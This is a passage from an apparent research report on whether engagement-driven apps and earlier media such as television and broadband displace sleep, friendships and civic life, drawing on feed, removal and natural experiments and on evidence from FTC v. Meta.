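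Meta will pay about $5 billion of the total, and restrict teenagers further, only if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept comparable limits and payments. One practical reason to apply the same limits to every company is that teenagers who face restrictions on one app "simply move to another", according to a statement quoted in Scientific American. If so, a limit on Meta alone would mostly help its competitors, and teenagers would regain little time for anything else.

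An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents. That could make the settlement the largest test so far of what teenagers do when an app stops trying to keep them using it. But Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to treat the audit reports as confidential.

### Experiments that change the feed

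Facebook and Instagram normally rank posts by what they predict each user will respond to. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta instead showed the newest posts first to randomly chosen users who had agreed to take part. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report the results in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* For three months, only the order of posts changed, while the app, the users' friends and the pool of posts stayed the same.

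People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and about a tenth less on Instagram than those who kept the ranked one. People who lost Instagram's ranking moved some of that time to its competitors TikTok and YouTube. The researchers were studying politics and found no significant change in polarisation or political knowledge. They did not set out to learn whether people slept longer or saw more of their friends.

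The Facebook users in Goodman and colleagues' experiment spent 75 minutes a day on the site when it was free. A fifth of that is 15 minutes, about as much as they would have cut back if charged $1 an hour. By this rough comparison, which spans different samples and years, ranking increased time on Facebook by about as much as a charge of $1 an hour would have reduced it.

This is the closest research has come to separating the incentive's effect from the product's, but the comparison isn't exact. A firm with no engagement target would still have to order posts somehow, and it might rank them by what users say they want to see. Part of the one-fifth drop in time spent probably reflects a less useful feed, where a cousin's wedding could be buried under twenty posts from a news page. The figure therefore probably overstates how much time the engagement target adds. On the other hand, participants'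 friends were still posting for a ranked feed, which may have made the measured effect smaller. Allcott and colleagues also note how much short-form video has grown since 2020. Ranking may matter more in a feed of strangers' clips than in one made up mostly of friends' posts.

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, and what they wrote became less toxic. A related survey experiment suggested that toxic material attracts people by making them curious, and that it can raise engagement without making them better off.

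A platform that hid hostile content would lose users' time and advertising revenue. This can affect what a firm builds even if its ranking formula doesn't include hostility. A team that launches whatever raises time spent will tend to reject a strict filter, because the filter reduces time spent in a short test. The filter might still pass a longer test if hostility eventually drives people away, but a six-week test is too short to show that.

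In a more recent experiment, Dekker, Baumgartner and Sumter (2025) had TikTok users switch to a less personalised feed. According to *Addictive Platform Features and Digital Addiction* (Harpenau, Taş and Wiewiorra, 2025), people opened TikTok less often, spent less time there and regulated their own use better, but they enjoyed it less. Personalisation had evidently been giving them something they liked as well as making the app harder to put down, so the result gives some support to those who defend heavy use as a sign of value as well as to their critics. The paper also describes a Spotify experiment by Holtz and colleagues (2020), in which personalised podcast recommendations increased listening.

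### Autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications

There is less evidence on individual features. In a study of Netflix by Schaffner and colleagues (2025), turning off autoplay significantly reduced average viewing time and session length. This seems to conflict with Ichihashi and Kim's prediction that platforms with a flat price add no addictive features. Perhaps most viewers like autoplay, in which case it would not count as addictive in their model. Or Netflix may believe that people who watch more are less likely to cancel.

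Research on how viewers feel suggests that both explanations are partly true. Chaudhary and colleagues (2022) had users of four streaming services keep diaries over 228 viewing sessions. People actively liked what autoplay offered at first, then gradually slipped into letting it run. Some enjoyed the programmes but regretted how long they had watched. Lukoff and colleagues (2021) found that autoplay and recommendations weakened YouTube users' sense of control, while playlists and search supported it. All four features help people find videos, but playlists and search let the viewer choose the next one.

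Harpenau and colleagues asked 3,252 people in Germany in late 2025 how such features affected them on social networks, video platforms or shopping sites. Most reported no noticeable effect on their time. Among the rest, more people thought that the features prolonged their use than shortened it, especially infinite scroll, autoplay and personalisation. Those who reported stronger effects also scored higher on a scale of addiction. The features may foster addiction, or people who already struggle to stop may be more aware of what keeps them there.

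The majority's answer is weak evidence that the features have no effect. A change that adds 18 seconds a day can win an A/B test, even though no user could be expected to notice it. For notifications, the survey and Facebook's own test measure different things. A person who doesn't feel that alerts prolong her visits may still visit more often because of them.

### From longer use to weaker alternatives

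Together, the records and the experiments make it unlikely that engagement targets leave products unchanged. Meta set goals for how long people used its products, rewarded teams that raised engagement and, by one former employee's account, rejected a better design because it would have reduced clicks. The records alone can't show that this affected users, since firms often miss their goals. The experiments provide that evidence, because people spent noticeably less time on a service when the ranking, the toxic posts or the autoplay was removed.

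The evidence is much thinner on what the extra time replaced. Instagram's ranking took some time from TikTok and YouTube, as any competitor tries to do. No feed experiment has tested whether ranking weakens friendships or skills, and the existing designs would probably miss such an effect because they last only weeks or months and change the feed of one person whose friends are all still online. In a better test, a platform would spend a year ranking the feeds of whole schools or towns by what users say they value, and would record how often people saw each other as well as how long they scrolled. Meta has the data on schools to run such a test, and its surveys on problematic use already cover sleep and relationships.

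## Where the time goes when people give up an app

Nobody can observe the life a user would have led without an app, but researchers can take the app away and record what happens. A *removal experiment* blocks a product, limits it or pays people to give it up, and tracks what they do instead. Its most useful result is the diversion ratio:

diversion ratio = extra minutes on the other activity ÷ minutes given up on the product

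Someone who watches 30 fewer minutes of video a day and reads for 6 more minutes has a diversion ratio from video to reading of 20%. If the list of activities covers the whole day, the ratios add up to 100%.

### An hour less on Facebook

The payment experiment by Goodman and colleagues gives the most detailed set of ratios. In June 2023, 3,500 American adults took part in the Facebook half and 2,768 in the Instagram half. Software on their Android phones logged the minutes they spent in each app. In the last three weeks, the people paid $4 an hour to cut back on Facebook spent 56 fewer minutes a day on it than the control group, and 22 more minutes a day off the phone. The diversion ratio from Facebook to time off the phone was therefore 39% (22/56).

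Applied to a cut of 60 minutes a day, the ratios work out as follows:

| Where the hour goes | Cut from Facebook | Cut from Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Off the phone | 24 minutes (39%) | 18 minutes (29%) |
| Snapchat and Meta's other social network | 3 minutes (6%) | 9 minutes (16%) |
| All other apps | 33 minutes (55%) | 33 minutes (55%) |
| – of which games | 9 minutes | 2 minutes |
| – of which web browsers | 6 minutes | 11 minutes |
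| – of which YouTube | 5 minutes | 11 minutes |
| – of which TikTok | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |

Goodman and colleagues call the first row offline time, but they calculated it by subtracting logged phone use from 24 hours, so it includes sleep, television and anything people did on a laptop. Someone who watched a film on television instead of using Facebook counts as having gone offline, as does someone who visited her sister. (Participants couldn't earn money by moving their Facebook use to a laptop, because the payments were based on Meta's own records of their use.) Jeffrey Hall thinks time on social media mostly replaced television, work and housework, and the first row doesn't separate any of these from time with friends.

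The 39% estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 58%. The interval for Instagram is about zero to 59%.

Even so, people spent more of the freed time on their phones than their usual habits would suggest. Before the experiment, the Facebook group used their phones for 424 minutes a day, 70 of them on Facebook. If they slept for eight hours, they spent about 60% of their waking time outside Facebook off the phone. If they had divided the freed time the same way, about 60% of it would have gone off the phone, compared with the 39% that did. Many of them seem to have picked up the phone as before and opened something else.

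A diversion ratio doesn't show whether the new activity met the same need. Nine minutes diverted to games could mean that people had mostly used Facebook to pass the time, or that they had lost touch with relatives and were playing games instead.

### The ruling in FTC v. Meta

The experiment later came up in court, where the Federal Trade Commission argued that Facebook and Instagram compete only with Snapchat and a small network called MeWe in a market for keeping up with friends and family. Meta said that it also competes with TikTok and YouTube. On November 18, 2025, Judge James Boasberg sided with Meta. According to *Key Excerpts* (Lima-Strong, 2025), Boasberg found the case for including TikTok in the market overwhelming and the case for YouTube more debatable, but said that Meta would not have a monopoly even if YouTube were excluded.

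To define a market, courts ask whether a single firm that owned every product in it could profitably make them all slightly worse, typically by about 5%. If too many customers would turn to something else, the market is wider than that. Nobody had measured this for Meta's apps, so Boasberg relied on the payment experiment, which he considered the best single piece of evidence, and on four occasions when an app disappeared:

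| What disappeared | For how long | What happened to other apps |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2018 | 90 minutes | Time on Facebook rose by 7% |
| TikTok in India, 2020 | a continuing ban, measured for nine months | Time on Facebook rose by more than 60% and on Instagram by 150% |
| Facebook and Instagram, October 2021 | several hours | TikTok gained the most time, then YouTube; Snapchat gained less than a third as much as TikTok |
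| TikTok in the United States, January 2025 | about half a day | Time on Instagram rose by 58% to 72% and on Facebook by 10% to 12% |

Use of Meta's apps in India might have grown without the ban, so John List, a co-author of the payment experiment and an expert witness for Meta, compared India with a weighted mix of other countries where use had followed the same path before the ban. In this comparison group, Facebook use was flat over the nine months and Instagram use grew by about 25%. The ban seems to have roughly doubled the time Indians spent on Instagram.

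List also adjusted the payment experiment's results because activities that already take up a lot of time attract more of the freed minutes anyway. He divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of people's time beforehand. For those who cut Facebook, the result was 4 for Instagram, 2.7 for TikTok, 2.1 for YouTube and 1.9 for Snapchat, and not much above 1 for any other app. So people did look for something like Facebook, even though the apps most like it received few of the minutes. This counts against the idea that all activities are equally good substitutes.

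The evidence leaves little doubt that the big apps take time from one another. Some of the time Instagram gains comes from TikTok, as in Ichihashi and Kim's case of scarce attention. But the outage figures compare apps only with other apps, so they leave out people who put the phone down when Facebook stopped working. The court didn't need to count those people because it was asking whether rivals stop Meta from acting as a monopolist. The payment experiment did count time off the phone, and that time increased more than time on any single app.

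The trial also produced evidence of displacement inside an app. When Meta gave Reels, its short-video feed, to some Instagram users and withheld it from others, those with Reels spent less time on their main feed and marginally less on Stories, the two places where friends post publicly. Boasberg took this to mean that strangers' videos compete with friends' posts. A feature Meta built to win time back from TikTok therefore also drew people away from their friends' posts. They may have kept in touch by private message instead, which the trial evidence suggests is now the main way people share with friends on Meta's apps.

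### Friends, television and the news

Researchers have to ask people what they do off the phone. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) did this in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, with 2,743 American Facebook users recruited in the autumn of 2018. They first asked how much money each person would need to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. Of the 61% who named less than $102, they paid a randomly chosen group $102 to deactivate and used the rest for comparison. More than 90% of the paid group complied, which freed an average of 60 minutes a day.

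Afterwards both groups rated, on a scale of one to five, whether they had spent less or more time than usual on various activities. People without Facebook scored 0.17 points higher for watching television alone, 0.23 higher for other solitary offline activities and 0.14 higher for time with friends and family. These scores can't be converted into minutes, so they don't give a diversion ratio for friends, but they suggest that solitary activities gained at least as much as time with friends and family did.

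The social gains from four weeks without Facebook were modest in other ways too. People reported slightly more kinds of offline activity in the past week, mainly dinners out, meeting friends and seeing parents. But they didn't list more friends they had met in person, and they talked to friends on the phone about as much as before.

Some people could still return to their old activities. One participant had gone back to books and to the piano, a daily habit "until the phone took over". This is the mildest form of displacement, because the participant still had the piano and could still play it.

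People without Facebook spent eight fewer minutes a day on news, a drop of 15%, and did not significantly increase their use of newspapers, radio or television news. They also did slightly worse on a quiz about current events, by 0.14 points out of 10. By the removal test, Facebook looks a little like a load-bearing product for news, because its loss left a need partly unmet. However, the test requires that people once had another source and let it lapse. Some may have followed the news only because Facebook kept showing it to them, and others might have found a new source if the experiment had lasted longer.

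Allcott and colleagues seem to contradict Goodman and colleagues on one point. Allcott's participants said they had spent less time on other social media and other online activities, whereas phone logs in the payment experiment show that other apps gained 61% of the time cut from Facebook. Part of the explanation may be that deactivating Facebook also limits the use of other sites and apps. People without an account can't follow Facebook links to other sites, and some probably stayed out of Spotify or Tinder because logging in through Facebook would have reactivated their accounts. People in the payment experiment still had Facebook and used it for some minutes each day. Memory may explain the rest, since people who have given up Facebook for a month may feel that they have been online less in general, an impression that wouldn't affect phone logs.

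### One app, several apps or the whole phone

What people do after losing an app depends on what else they can still open. Aridor (2022), in *Market Definition in the Attention Economy*, studied this by installing parental-control software on the Android phones of 374 people, mostly from university pools of research volunteers. In April 2021 the software blocked Instagram for 124 of them and YouTube for 127, for one or two weeks, and blocked neither app for the other 123.

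People who lost Instagram increased their time on other social apps by about 23% and on messaging apps by about 10%, though the messaging increase was only marginally significant. One of them had mainly used Instagram to talk to people and managed easily: "I just used regular text, video call, and Snapchat to keep up socially." People who lost YouTube increased their time on social apps by about 15% but spent no more time on other entertainment apps. They also spent an extra 3.5 minutes a day on newly installed apps, which suggests that some had no ready substitute and looked for one.

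By Aridor's estimates, however, most of the time went off the phone:

| What people gave up | Share of the time that left the phone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, cut for pay (Goodman and colleagues) | 39% | 21% to 58% |
| Instagram, cut for pay (Goodman and colleagues) | 29% | 0% to 59% |
| Instagram, blocked (Aridor) | 82% | 26% to 94% |
| YouTube, blocked (Aridor) | 93% | 71% to 95% |

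The intervals around the two Instagram figures overlap between 26% and 59%, so the difference between them may not be real. Aridor's sample was also younger and much smaller. As in the payment experiment, time off the phone isn't necessarily time away from screens. Aridor told participants they could still use the blocked service on a computer, and browser records show that the YouTube group watched about nine more minutes of it a day there. That is nearly a fifth of the 49 minutes YouTube users had spent on it by phone, so part of the 93% was YouTube watched on a computer.

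*Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance* (Collis and Eggers, 2022) closed that gap by tracking computers as well as phones. The study followed students at the University of Groningen in the Netherlands for three academic terms. For about two and a half months in the second term, half the students could spend no more than 10 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat across all their devices. These students moved to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and spent no less total time on their devices than the other students. Neither their grades nor their well-being changed significantly.

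Two and a half months is long for a study of this kind. A diary study by Hall and colleagues asked people to abstain for one to four weeks and relied on their own reports of use. A longer restriction gives people time to settle into a new routine, which for these students meant using another app. If they had used social media mainly to talk to friends, they lost very little, because nearly everyone they knew was probably on WhatsApp too. Meta owns WhatsApp, so the company kept some of their time.

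Limiting several apps together can have the same result. The University of Chicago students who jointly cut back on TikTok and Instagram moved most of the time to other social apps, leaving little for anything else. To get people off their screens, an experimenter has to limit more of the apps they would switch to.

In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025), researchers asked 467 people to install an app that cut off all internet access on their phones for two weeks, which also blocked the online apps they might otherwise have switched to. Calls and text messages still worked, as did the internet on other devices. One group started at once and the other two weeks later. In the first group, average phone use fell from 314 minutes a day to 161, then rose to 265 in the two weeks after the block ended.

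Here the time did move offline. People reported spending more of it socialising in person, exercising, being in nature, reading and pursuing hobbies. Castelo and colleagues combined these activities into one score, which rose by 0.70 standard deviations of the individual changes, while a similar score for television, online video and news fell by 0.41. People also felt more connected to others and slept a little longer, while their calls and messages stayed about the same. Facebook users reported the opposite change in viewing when they deactivated their accounts. The drop here, with television still available, suggests that much of the viewing had taken place on the phone.

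These results are weaker evidence than the halving of screen time. They compare people's own answers before and after the block, and everyone knew what the experiment was about, so some of the change may reflect their expectations. Only 119 of the 467 participants, about a quarter, kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days. About a third didn't complete all three surveys, and those who dropped out had started with worse mental health. The study may have the least data on the people who depended most on their phones.

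### Asking people to cut back

Removal works in these experiments because money or software enforces it. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes what happened when researchers only asked people to cut back. Bradley and colleagues, whose paper will appear in *Clinical Psychological Science*, ran four studies of iPhone users, most of them white women. The first three recruited 644 people under 30 and told some of them to limit social media for three weeks, generally to 30 minutes a day, down from nearly three hours.

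Of the 346 people with a time limit who supplied later data, only 10% stayed under 30 minutes in even one week. In the fourth study, of 229 young adults, the researchers raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders. More than half still didn't meet it on any of the 21 days, and only two met it every day. Well-being was no better in the groups with a limit than in those without one.

The studies provide very little evidence about how people would spend an hour freed from social media, because hardly anyone gave one up. They also don't show that cutting back has no benefits. They are useful because they show how unusual the conditions of the other experiments are. Critics of social media might attribute the failure to cut back to self-control problems, while defenders might say that people kept using something they valued. Another possible explanation is that the participants were not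 especially motivated and nothing happened to them if they ignored the limit.

Younger teenagers have had less choice about giving up apps. In the UK government's *Social media intervention research 2026* (2026), 13- to 17-year-olds in pilot restrictions said they went to bed earlier, concentrated better, and had more time for study and more contact with their families. The effects seemed more likely to last when the restrictions came with practical guidance and everyone treated them as the norm. If these accounts are accurate, the restrictions returned time to sleep and family, which the phone logs would have recorded only as time off the phone. But the accounts come from interviews, and teenagers who know that adults hope for better sleep may be inclined to report it.

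### What a few weeks without an app can't show

These experiments measure where time goes when people cut back on an app, which may differ from where that time came from when they adopted it. In the case of Facebook, 39% of the time people cut goes to activities off the phone. The same share of their Facebook time came from such activities only if giving up an app for a few weeks reverses the effects of having adopted it years ago.

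A removal experiment will miss displacement if the activity the app replaced is no longer available. For example, a man who played football every Thursday might start skipping games to stay in with his phone, and after a year the team replaces him. If an experimenter then blocks his apps for a month and he watches television on Thursdays, his diversion ratio is zero to football and 100% to television, although the apps had displaced football completely. The experiment can detect a shift in time if the old activity is still available, as the piano was for the participant in the Facebook study, but the ratio captures less of the displacement as the damage to the alternative grows.

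Antitrust lawyers call a version of this problem the *cellophane fallacy*. When a monopolist has already raised its price, customers are ready to switch to quite poor substitutes, and an outsider who sees them switch may conclude that the market is competitive. Boasberg considered the fallacy and thought it did little to weaken the evidence about Meta, because the order in which people turn to other apps would be the same either way. The problem is harder to dismiss for displacement, because people can only turn to the alternatives they have left. A high diversion ratio to games or television might reflect what people like best, or what they can still do at short notice.

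Short experiments can also overstate how much time people would spend with others if they gave up an app for good. Someone who knows that the block will last a fortnight may treat it as a holiday and visit everyone she has been neglecting. Her friends might not want to see her that often all year.

India's TikTok ban suggests that people take months to adjust to losing an app. Indians were spending just over 20% more time on Facebook two weeks after the ban, and over 60% more after nine months. A two-week experiment would have caught only about a third of the nine-month change. The ban also removed TikTok for everyone at once, whereas in most experiments one person leaves while her friends stay. Aridor expects substitution to be larger when whole networks move together, because people can agree on where to go next. The Indian figures cover only Meta's own apps, so they can't show whether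 people spent more time with friends. The best place to study that would be a country that permanently lost a very popular app.

All of these studies measure the effect of the whole product, which is larger than the effect of the incentive. A rough comparison with the chronological feed suggests that ranking posts adds about 15 minutes a day to Facebook use. If those minutes came from the same places that freed minutes go to, about 6 came from time off the phone, less than 1 from Instagram and Snapchat, and 8 from other apps. Six minutes a day is about 36 hours a year, some of it sleep or television and some time with other people.

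Even that calculation treats all minutes on Facebook alike. The payment experiment removed about two-thirds of people's use, including minutes they valued a good deal. A ranking change adds minutes at the margin, perhaps late at night when the user might otherwise have gone to sleep. To learn what those minutes replace, a firm would have to log what people do off the app in the same tests it uses to choose its designs.

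## What happened to social life as television, broadband and phones spread

To study how a new technology affects social life, researchers compare changes in places that got it early with changes in places that got it late. They use this method because blocking one person's apps for a month can't show whether a town's clubs dwindled over twenty years. The comparison works as a *natural experiment* if the reason for the delay, such as a mountain or a licensing dispute, has nothing to do with how sociable people are.

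Suppose television reaches one group of towns in 1950 and another in 1955. The figures are invented:

| Share of adults who belong to a club | 1949 | 1954 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns with television from 1950 | 40% | 34% | −6 points |
| Towns with television from 1955 | 36% | 34% | −2 points |

Club membership fell by 6 points in towns with television and by 2 points in towns without it, so television may have caused the 4-point difference. A comparison of 1954 alone would show no difference, because membership was the same in both groups that year. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without television, so researchers check whether their membership moved in parallel in earlier years. Unlike most removal experiments, the comparison also picks up effects on people who never bought a television but whose club closed.

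### Television

The political scientist Robert Putnam made the best-known case against television in *Bowling Alone* (2000). He argued that Americans had been withdrawing from civic life since the 1960s, and that television and other home entertainment had taken time they used to spend with other people. But Olken (2009) points out in *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* that Putnam's evidence that television caused these changes came from one study of three isolated Canadian communities.

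Television spread unevenly across the United States, partly by accident. The government banned new stations during the Second World War, then stopped issuing licences from 1948 to 1952 because neighbouring stations were interfering with each other. Early signals also reached small rural counties around the big cities, so Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, could compare similar counties that got television years apart. He estimates that television reduced turnout in midterm congressional elections by 2% per decade, which accounts for half of the decline in those elections since the 1950s. In presidential years it accounts for about a quarter, but that estimate is not statistically significant. An effect that builds this slowly would not show up in a four-week experiment.

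The main weakness for this report is that voting is a poor measure of social life. Gentzkow attributes the effect on voting to people losing political information, not to their seeing less of each other. When television arrived, people read fewer newspapers and listened to less radio, both of which covered local politics better, and many viewers didn't replace the information they lost. In 1952, people in counties with television were less able to name the candidates for Congress.

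Olken's study of Indonesia measures social life much more directly. He surveyed more than 600 villages in Java, where mountains block the signal to some villages and not others. Each extra channel a village could receive added about 14 minutes a day of television and radio. It was also associated with about 7% fewer social groups, such as savings clubs, neighbourhood associations and school committees, or about a dozen fewer in the average village, which had 179. The typical adult took part in about 4% fewer kinds of activity over three months, and did not make up for this by gathering informally more often.

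This is the best evidence in any of these studies for the deepest level of displacement, where the alternative itself closes. Even villagers who never watched television had fewer groups to join. However, Olken can't separate television from radio, because villages with good reception for one usually had it for the other. The Java survey also compares villages at one point in time, and those with better reception may have differed in other ways, so Olken also used national data from before and after private channels began broadcasting in 1993. Each added channel reduced a person's chance of taking part in any organisation by 2.4 percentage points.

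Some of the lost participation may not have mattered much. Where reception was better, fewer people attended meetings about a village road project, but just as many spoke at them and no more of the money went missing. However, people there also reported trusting others less, which is harder to explain by a lack of time.

### Broadband

Longer copper wires slow down broadband, so home internet speeds in Britain long depended on the distance to the telephone exchange. Engineers in the 1930s had placed the exchanges without regard to the distance to each house, since a longer wire did not make calls sound worse. Geraci, Nardotto and colleagues (2022), in *Broadband Internet and social capital*, matched these distances to surveys that followed the same people for years before and after broadband took off in 2005.

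People who lived 1.8 kilometres closer to an exchange became 4.7% less likely to take part in civic organisations of any kind. The fall was 10.3% for volunteering groups and 19% for political parties. The absolute changes were small because few people belonged to such groups to begin with. About 3% of people were involved in a party, so a fall of 19% is roughly half a percentage point.

Friendships held up better. Geraci and colleagues found no significant effect on how often people met friends or talked to neighbours. For the same 1.8 kilometres, their estimate rules out a fall of more than about 2% in the share who met friends at least weekly. But the data on friends stop in 2008, before most people in Britain used social media, and a weekly threshold would miss a drop from five evenings a week to two.

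The largest weakness is that living 1.8 kilometres closer to an exchange reduced participation by 1.3 percentage points but made people only about 0.9 points more likely to report having broadband at home, so new subscribers can't account for the whole effect. Faster connections may plausibly have changed how existing subscribers spent their evenings, and many people didn't know what kind of connection they had. The other explanation is that something else about living near an exchange changed after 2005, but this is less likely because distance did not predict changes in participation before then.

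A German study reached nearly the opposite conclusion. After reunification, the state telephone company installed an advanced fibre system for 11% of East German households. The system worked very well for phone calls but turned out to be incompatible with the standard form of broadband. Bauernschuster, Falck and Woessmann, in *Surfing Alone?*, used this mistake to compare people in those areas with other East Germans. By 2008, people there were 8 percentage points less likely to have broadband. They had also become slightly less socially active than people elsewhere, by 0.11 standard deviations on an index of going out, seeing friends and relatives, volunteering and political involvement.

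If missing out on broadband made people less active, then having it made them more active. Scaled up to the effect of having broadband at home, the estimate is a gain of 1.3 standard deviations, which is too large to be believable and very imprecise. The data rule out a loss of more than about 0.16 standard deviations, but not a smaller one. Deutsche Telekom supplied the map of the fibre areas and paid for part of the research. The data end in 2009, when few Germans had smartphones.

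Geraci and colleagues suggest that the two countries differed because their people used the internet differently. In 2005 Britons were more likely to use it for shopping, gaming and other private entertainment, while Germans were more likely to use it to keep in touch with others and follow public affairs. Germans were also more involved in voluntary groups to start with. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers proposed it after seeing them, and two countries are too few to test it. Neither study found that people saw less of their friends.

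### Facebook on American campuses

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other colleges in stages, then opened to the general public in September 2006. In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Braghieri, Levy and Makarin matched its arrival at 775 colleges to a long-running health survey of students. After Facebook arrived, an index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations. That is about a fifth of the effect of losing a job, and equivalent to the number of students with depression rising from 25 to 27 in every hundred. The effect grew with longer exposure, at least over the first two and a half years.

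Braghieri and colleagues conclude that Facebook made students feel worse by making it easier to compare their own social lives unfavourably with other people's. The effects were larger among students who lived off campus, were poorer or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority. The study found no significant evidence that students felt worse because internet use was disrupting their lives, so displacement doesn't seem to have been the cause. A student who saw her friends as often as before could still feel worse because she now knew about the parties she had missed. This resembles the harm to outsiders in a collective trap, but here the outsiders could be Facebook users themselves.

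The results come from students' self-reports and concern a very different product from today's Facebook. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that the early service had no content feed or general photo sharing. The study is still valuable because, unlike most removal experiments, it covers a change that reached whole campuses at once.

### Time-use surveys and panel studies

Jeffrey Hall is the most prominent critic of the displacement hypothesis. His review with Dong Liu found that face-to-face time began to fall before social media and fell steadily. If social media had been a major cause, the decline might have steepened as people took it up.

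That is good evidence against a large, sudden effect of social media, but it doesn't rule out an effect of earlier media. The series begins in 1995, and 87% of American households already had a television by 1960. It ends in 2021, when the pandemic was still keeping people apart, so its last two years are a poor guide to the trend since. Hall attributes the decline to work and commuting, and the University of Kansas adds that people who work longer spend more of their leisure time alone. That could explain a 26-year decline only if working and commuting hours rose over the same period, or if some other pressure made people see less of each other.

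Hall also relies on studies that follow individuals. In 2018 Hall, Kearney and Xing reported two tests. The first used a national survey of 2,774 Americans from Generation X to test whether social media reduces direct social contact and thereby makes people feel worse. Those who had adopted social media in 2009 had less direct contact in 2011, but people whose use grew between those years reported higher well-being, so the researchers counted the result against the hypothesis. The finding about contact is more relevant to the narrower question of whether social media displaces contact, and it is what displacement would predict.

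In the second test, 116 people reported on their social media use and their conversations five times a day for five days. Using social media earlier in the day did not predict fewer face-to-face conversations later. A test this short can rule out some immediate displacement, but friendships take longer than five days to lapse. Hall and colleagues call the choice of time scale a critical question for future research.

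The results of other panel studies, which survey the same people more than once, conflict. Stevic, Schmuck and colleagues (2021), in *Are Smartphones Enhancing or Displacing Face-to-Face Communication With Close Ties?*, suggest this is because earlier researchers combined different uses. They surveyed German smartphone owners twice in 2018, four months apart. They separated communicative use, such as calls, messages and posting photos, from other use, such as reading news, watching videos and looking at people's profiles. Participants rated how often they did each activity on a six-point scale from "never" to "several times a day".

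Converted into percentages, their estimates for someone one point higher on the scale in the first survey are as follows:

| One point more of | Time with family four months later | Time with friends four months later |
|---|---|---|
| Communicative use | +28% | +45% |
| Other use | −18% | −24% |
| Both | +5% | +9% |

The last row combines the first two. People who did a lot of one kind of phone use also tended to do a lot of the other, so a study that measured only total use would have found almost nothing, even though the two kinds predicted opposite changes. The result fits the contrast between Germany and Britain, where people used broadband for different purposes. Neither kind of use predicted any change in how close people felt to their family and friends.

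The separate estimates are uncertain. The 45% estimate could plausibly be as low as 17% or as high as 80%, and Stevic and colleagues describe their effects as weak. Of the 833 people who answered the first survey, 45% dropped out before the second, and those who left had been using their phones more. The average age was 48, so the results may not apply to teenagers. People also send more messages when they are planning to see friends, which could produce part of the pattern even if phone use had no effect.

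Panel studies also have a limitation that rollout studies don't share, because they compare heavy users with light users in the same society. If half the members of a choir stay at home with their phones and the choir folds, the other half lose it too. Heavy and light users then have equally few evenings out, and a panel study finds no displacement. So Olken and Hall could both be right, Olken that whole villages lost groups and Hall that individual users see about as many people as non-users do.

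### What the commercial incentive added

Displacement evidently doesn't require engagement optimisation, since none of these technologies owed its effects to engagement testing on today's scale. An American station in the 1950s could learn how many households were watching, but it couldn't run A/B tests on its programmes. Facebook had no feed to rank when it spread across campuses, and British internet providers sold connections regardless of how people used them.

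That doesn't rule out the commercial incentive in a broader sense, since American stations earned money from advertising and wanted large audiences. A comparison with publicly owned television is more informative, and Canada in the 1950s provides an unusually clean one. The government allowed only one station in each area, so until 1958 places could get the public broadcaster or a private station, but not both. Bühler and Dickens (2024), in *From Couch to Poll*, estimate that television reduced voter turnout by 2 to 3 percentage points overall, and that all of the fall occurred in districts with public television.

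Public and private stations showed similar amounts of entertainment, and newspaper circulation fell about equally in both kinds of district. But in prime time, private stations broadcast about 40 minutes of locally produced information for every hour of national information, compared with 18 minutes on public stations. Local news was popular and cheap to make, and it helped private stations offset the cost of importing American shows. The profit motive therefore led them to replace much of the local news people had lost when they gave up the local paper.

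Sørensen (2016), in *The Impact of State Television on Voter Turnout*, found that state television modestly increased turnout in Norway when it spread in the 1960s and 1970s, because it became a major source of political information and made people more interested in politics.

| Where | Who ran the stations | Effect on turnout |
|---|---|---|
| United States | private | fell |
| Canada, private districts | private, with some public programmes | no fall |
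| Canada, public districts | public | fell |
| Norway | public | rose slightly |

Ownership doesn't predict the result. In all four cases, it seems to have mattered more whether television supplied the kind of political information that people had been getting elsewhere, or needed and didn't have. The table covers only turnout, though, and a channel with excellent local news could still keep people away from their friends. Canadian districts with private stations may also have differed in other ways from those with public ones, since private stations went to areas that the public broadcaster wasn't serving.

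There is no equally clean comparison for social life. Outside the capital, Indonesians had only the state channel until 1993, so Olken's national estimate measures what happened when private channels were added. Participation fell, but the private channels brought both a commercial motive and much more choice. A public broadcaster that launched ten entertaining channels might have reduced attendance at village meetings just as much.

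People who think engagement targets reward displacement can cite this history as evidence that products can wear away group life as a side effect of taking people's time, without anyone intending it. The history also weakens any claim that engagement metrics created the problem, though better tools for holding attention could still make it worse. Olken's estimates imply 0.30% fewer kinds of activity for each extra minute a day of television and radio. At that rate, the 15 minutes that ranking seems to add to Facebook use would reduce a person's range of activities by about 4.5%, or by just under 2% if we count only the six minutes that replace time off the phone. Because Olken studied Javanese villages, where life is very different from that of American Facebook users, these figures show only that an effect of a few percent is conceivable.

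Friendships survived broadband in both Britain and Germany, so defenders of heavy use can argue that people may have given up the commitments they valued least, such as party meetings, and kept the ones that mattered to them. But volunteering mainly benefits other people, so a volunteer's choice to stay at home is a poor guide to what her work was worth to them. Similarly, when a savings club closes because too few members turn up, the absent members' choices are a poor guide to what the club was worth to the rest.

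The Canadian results mainly support the view that the incentive depends on a firm's circumstances. The profit motive worked in viewers' favour there because local news happened to be cheap to produce. The results also count against judging a product only by whether its owner seeks a profit, since a public broadcaster with a mandate to serve the whole country reduced turnout more than the private stations did. Neither kind of station had a Canadian rival in its area, so private stations could make money from local news without competing with another channel for every minute of the evening.

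## Whether people can return to what they used before

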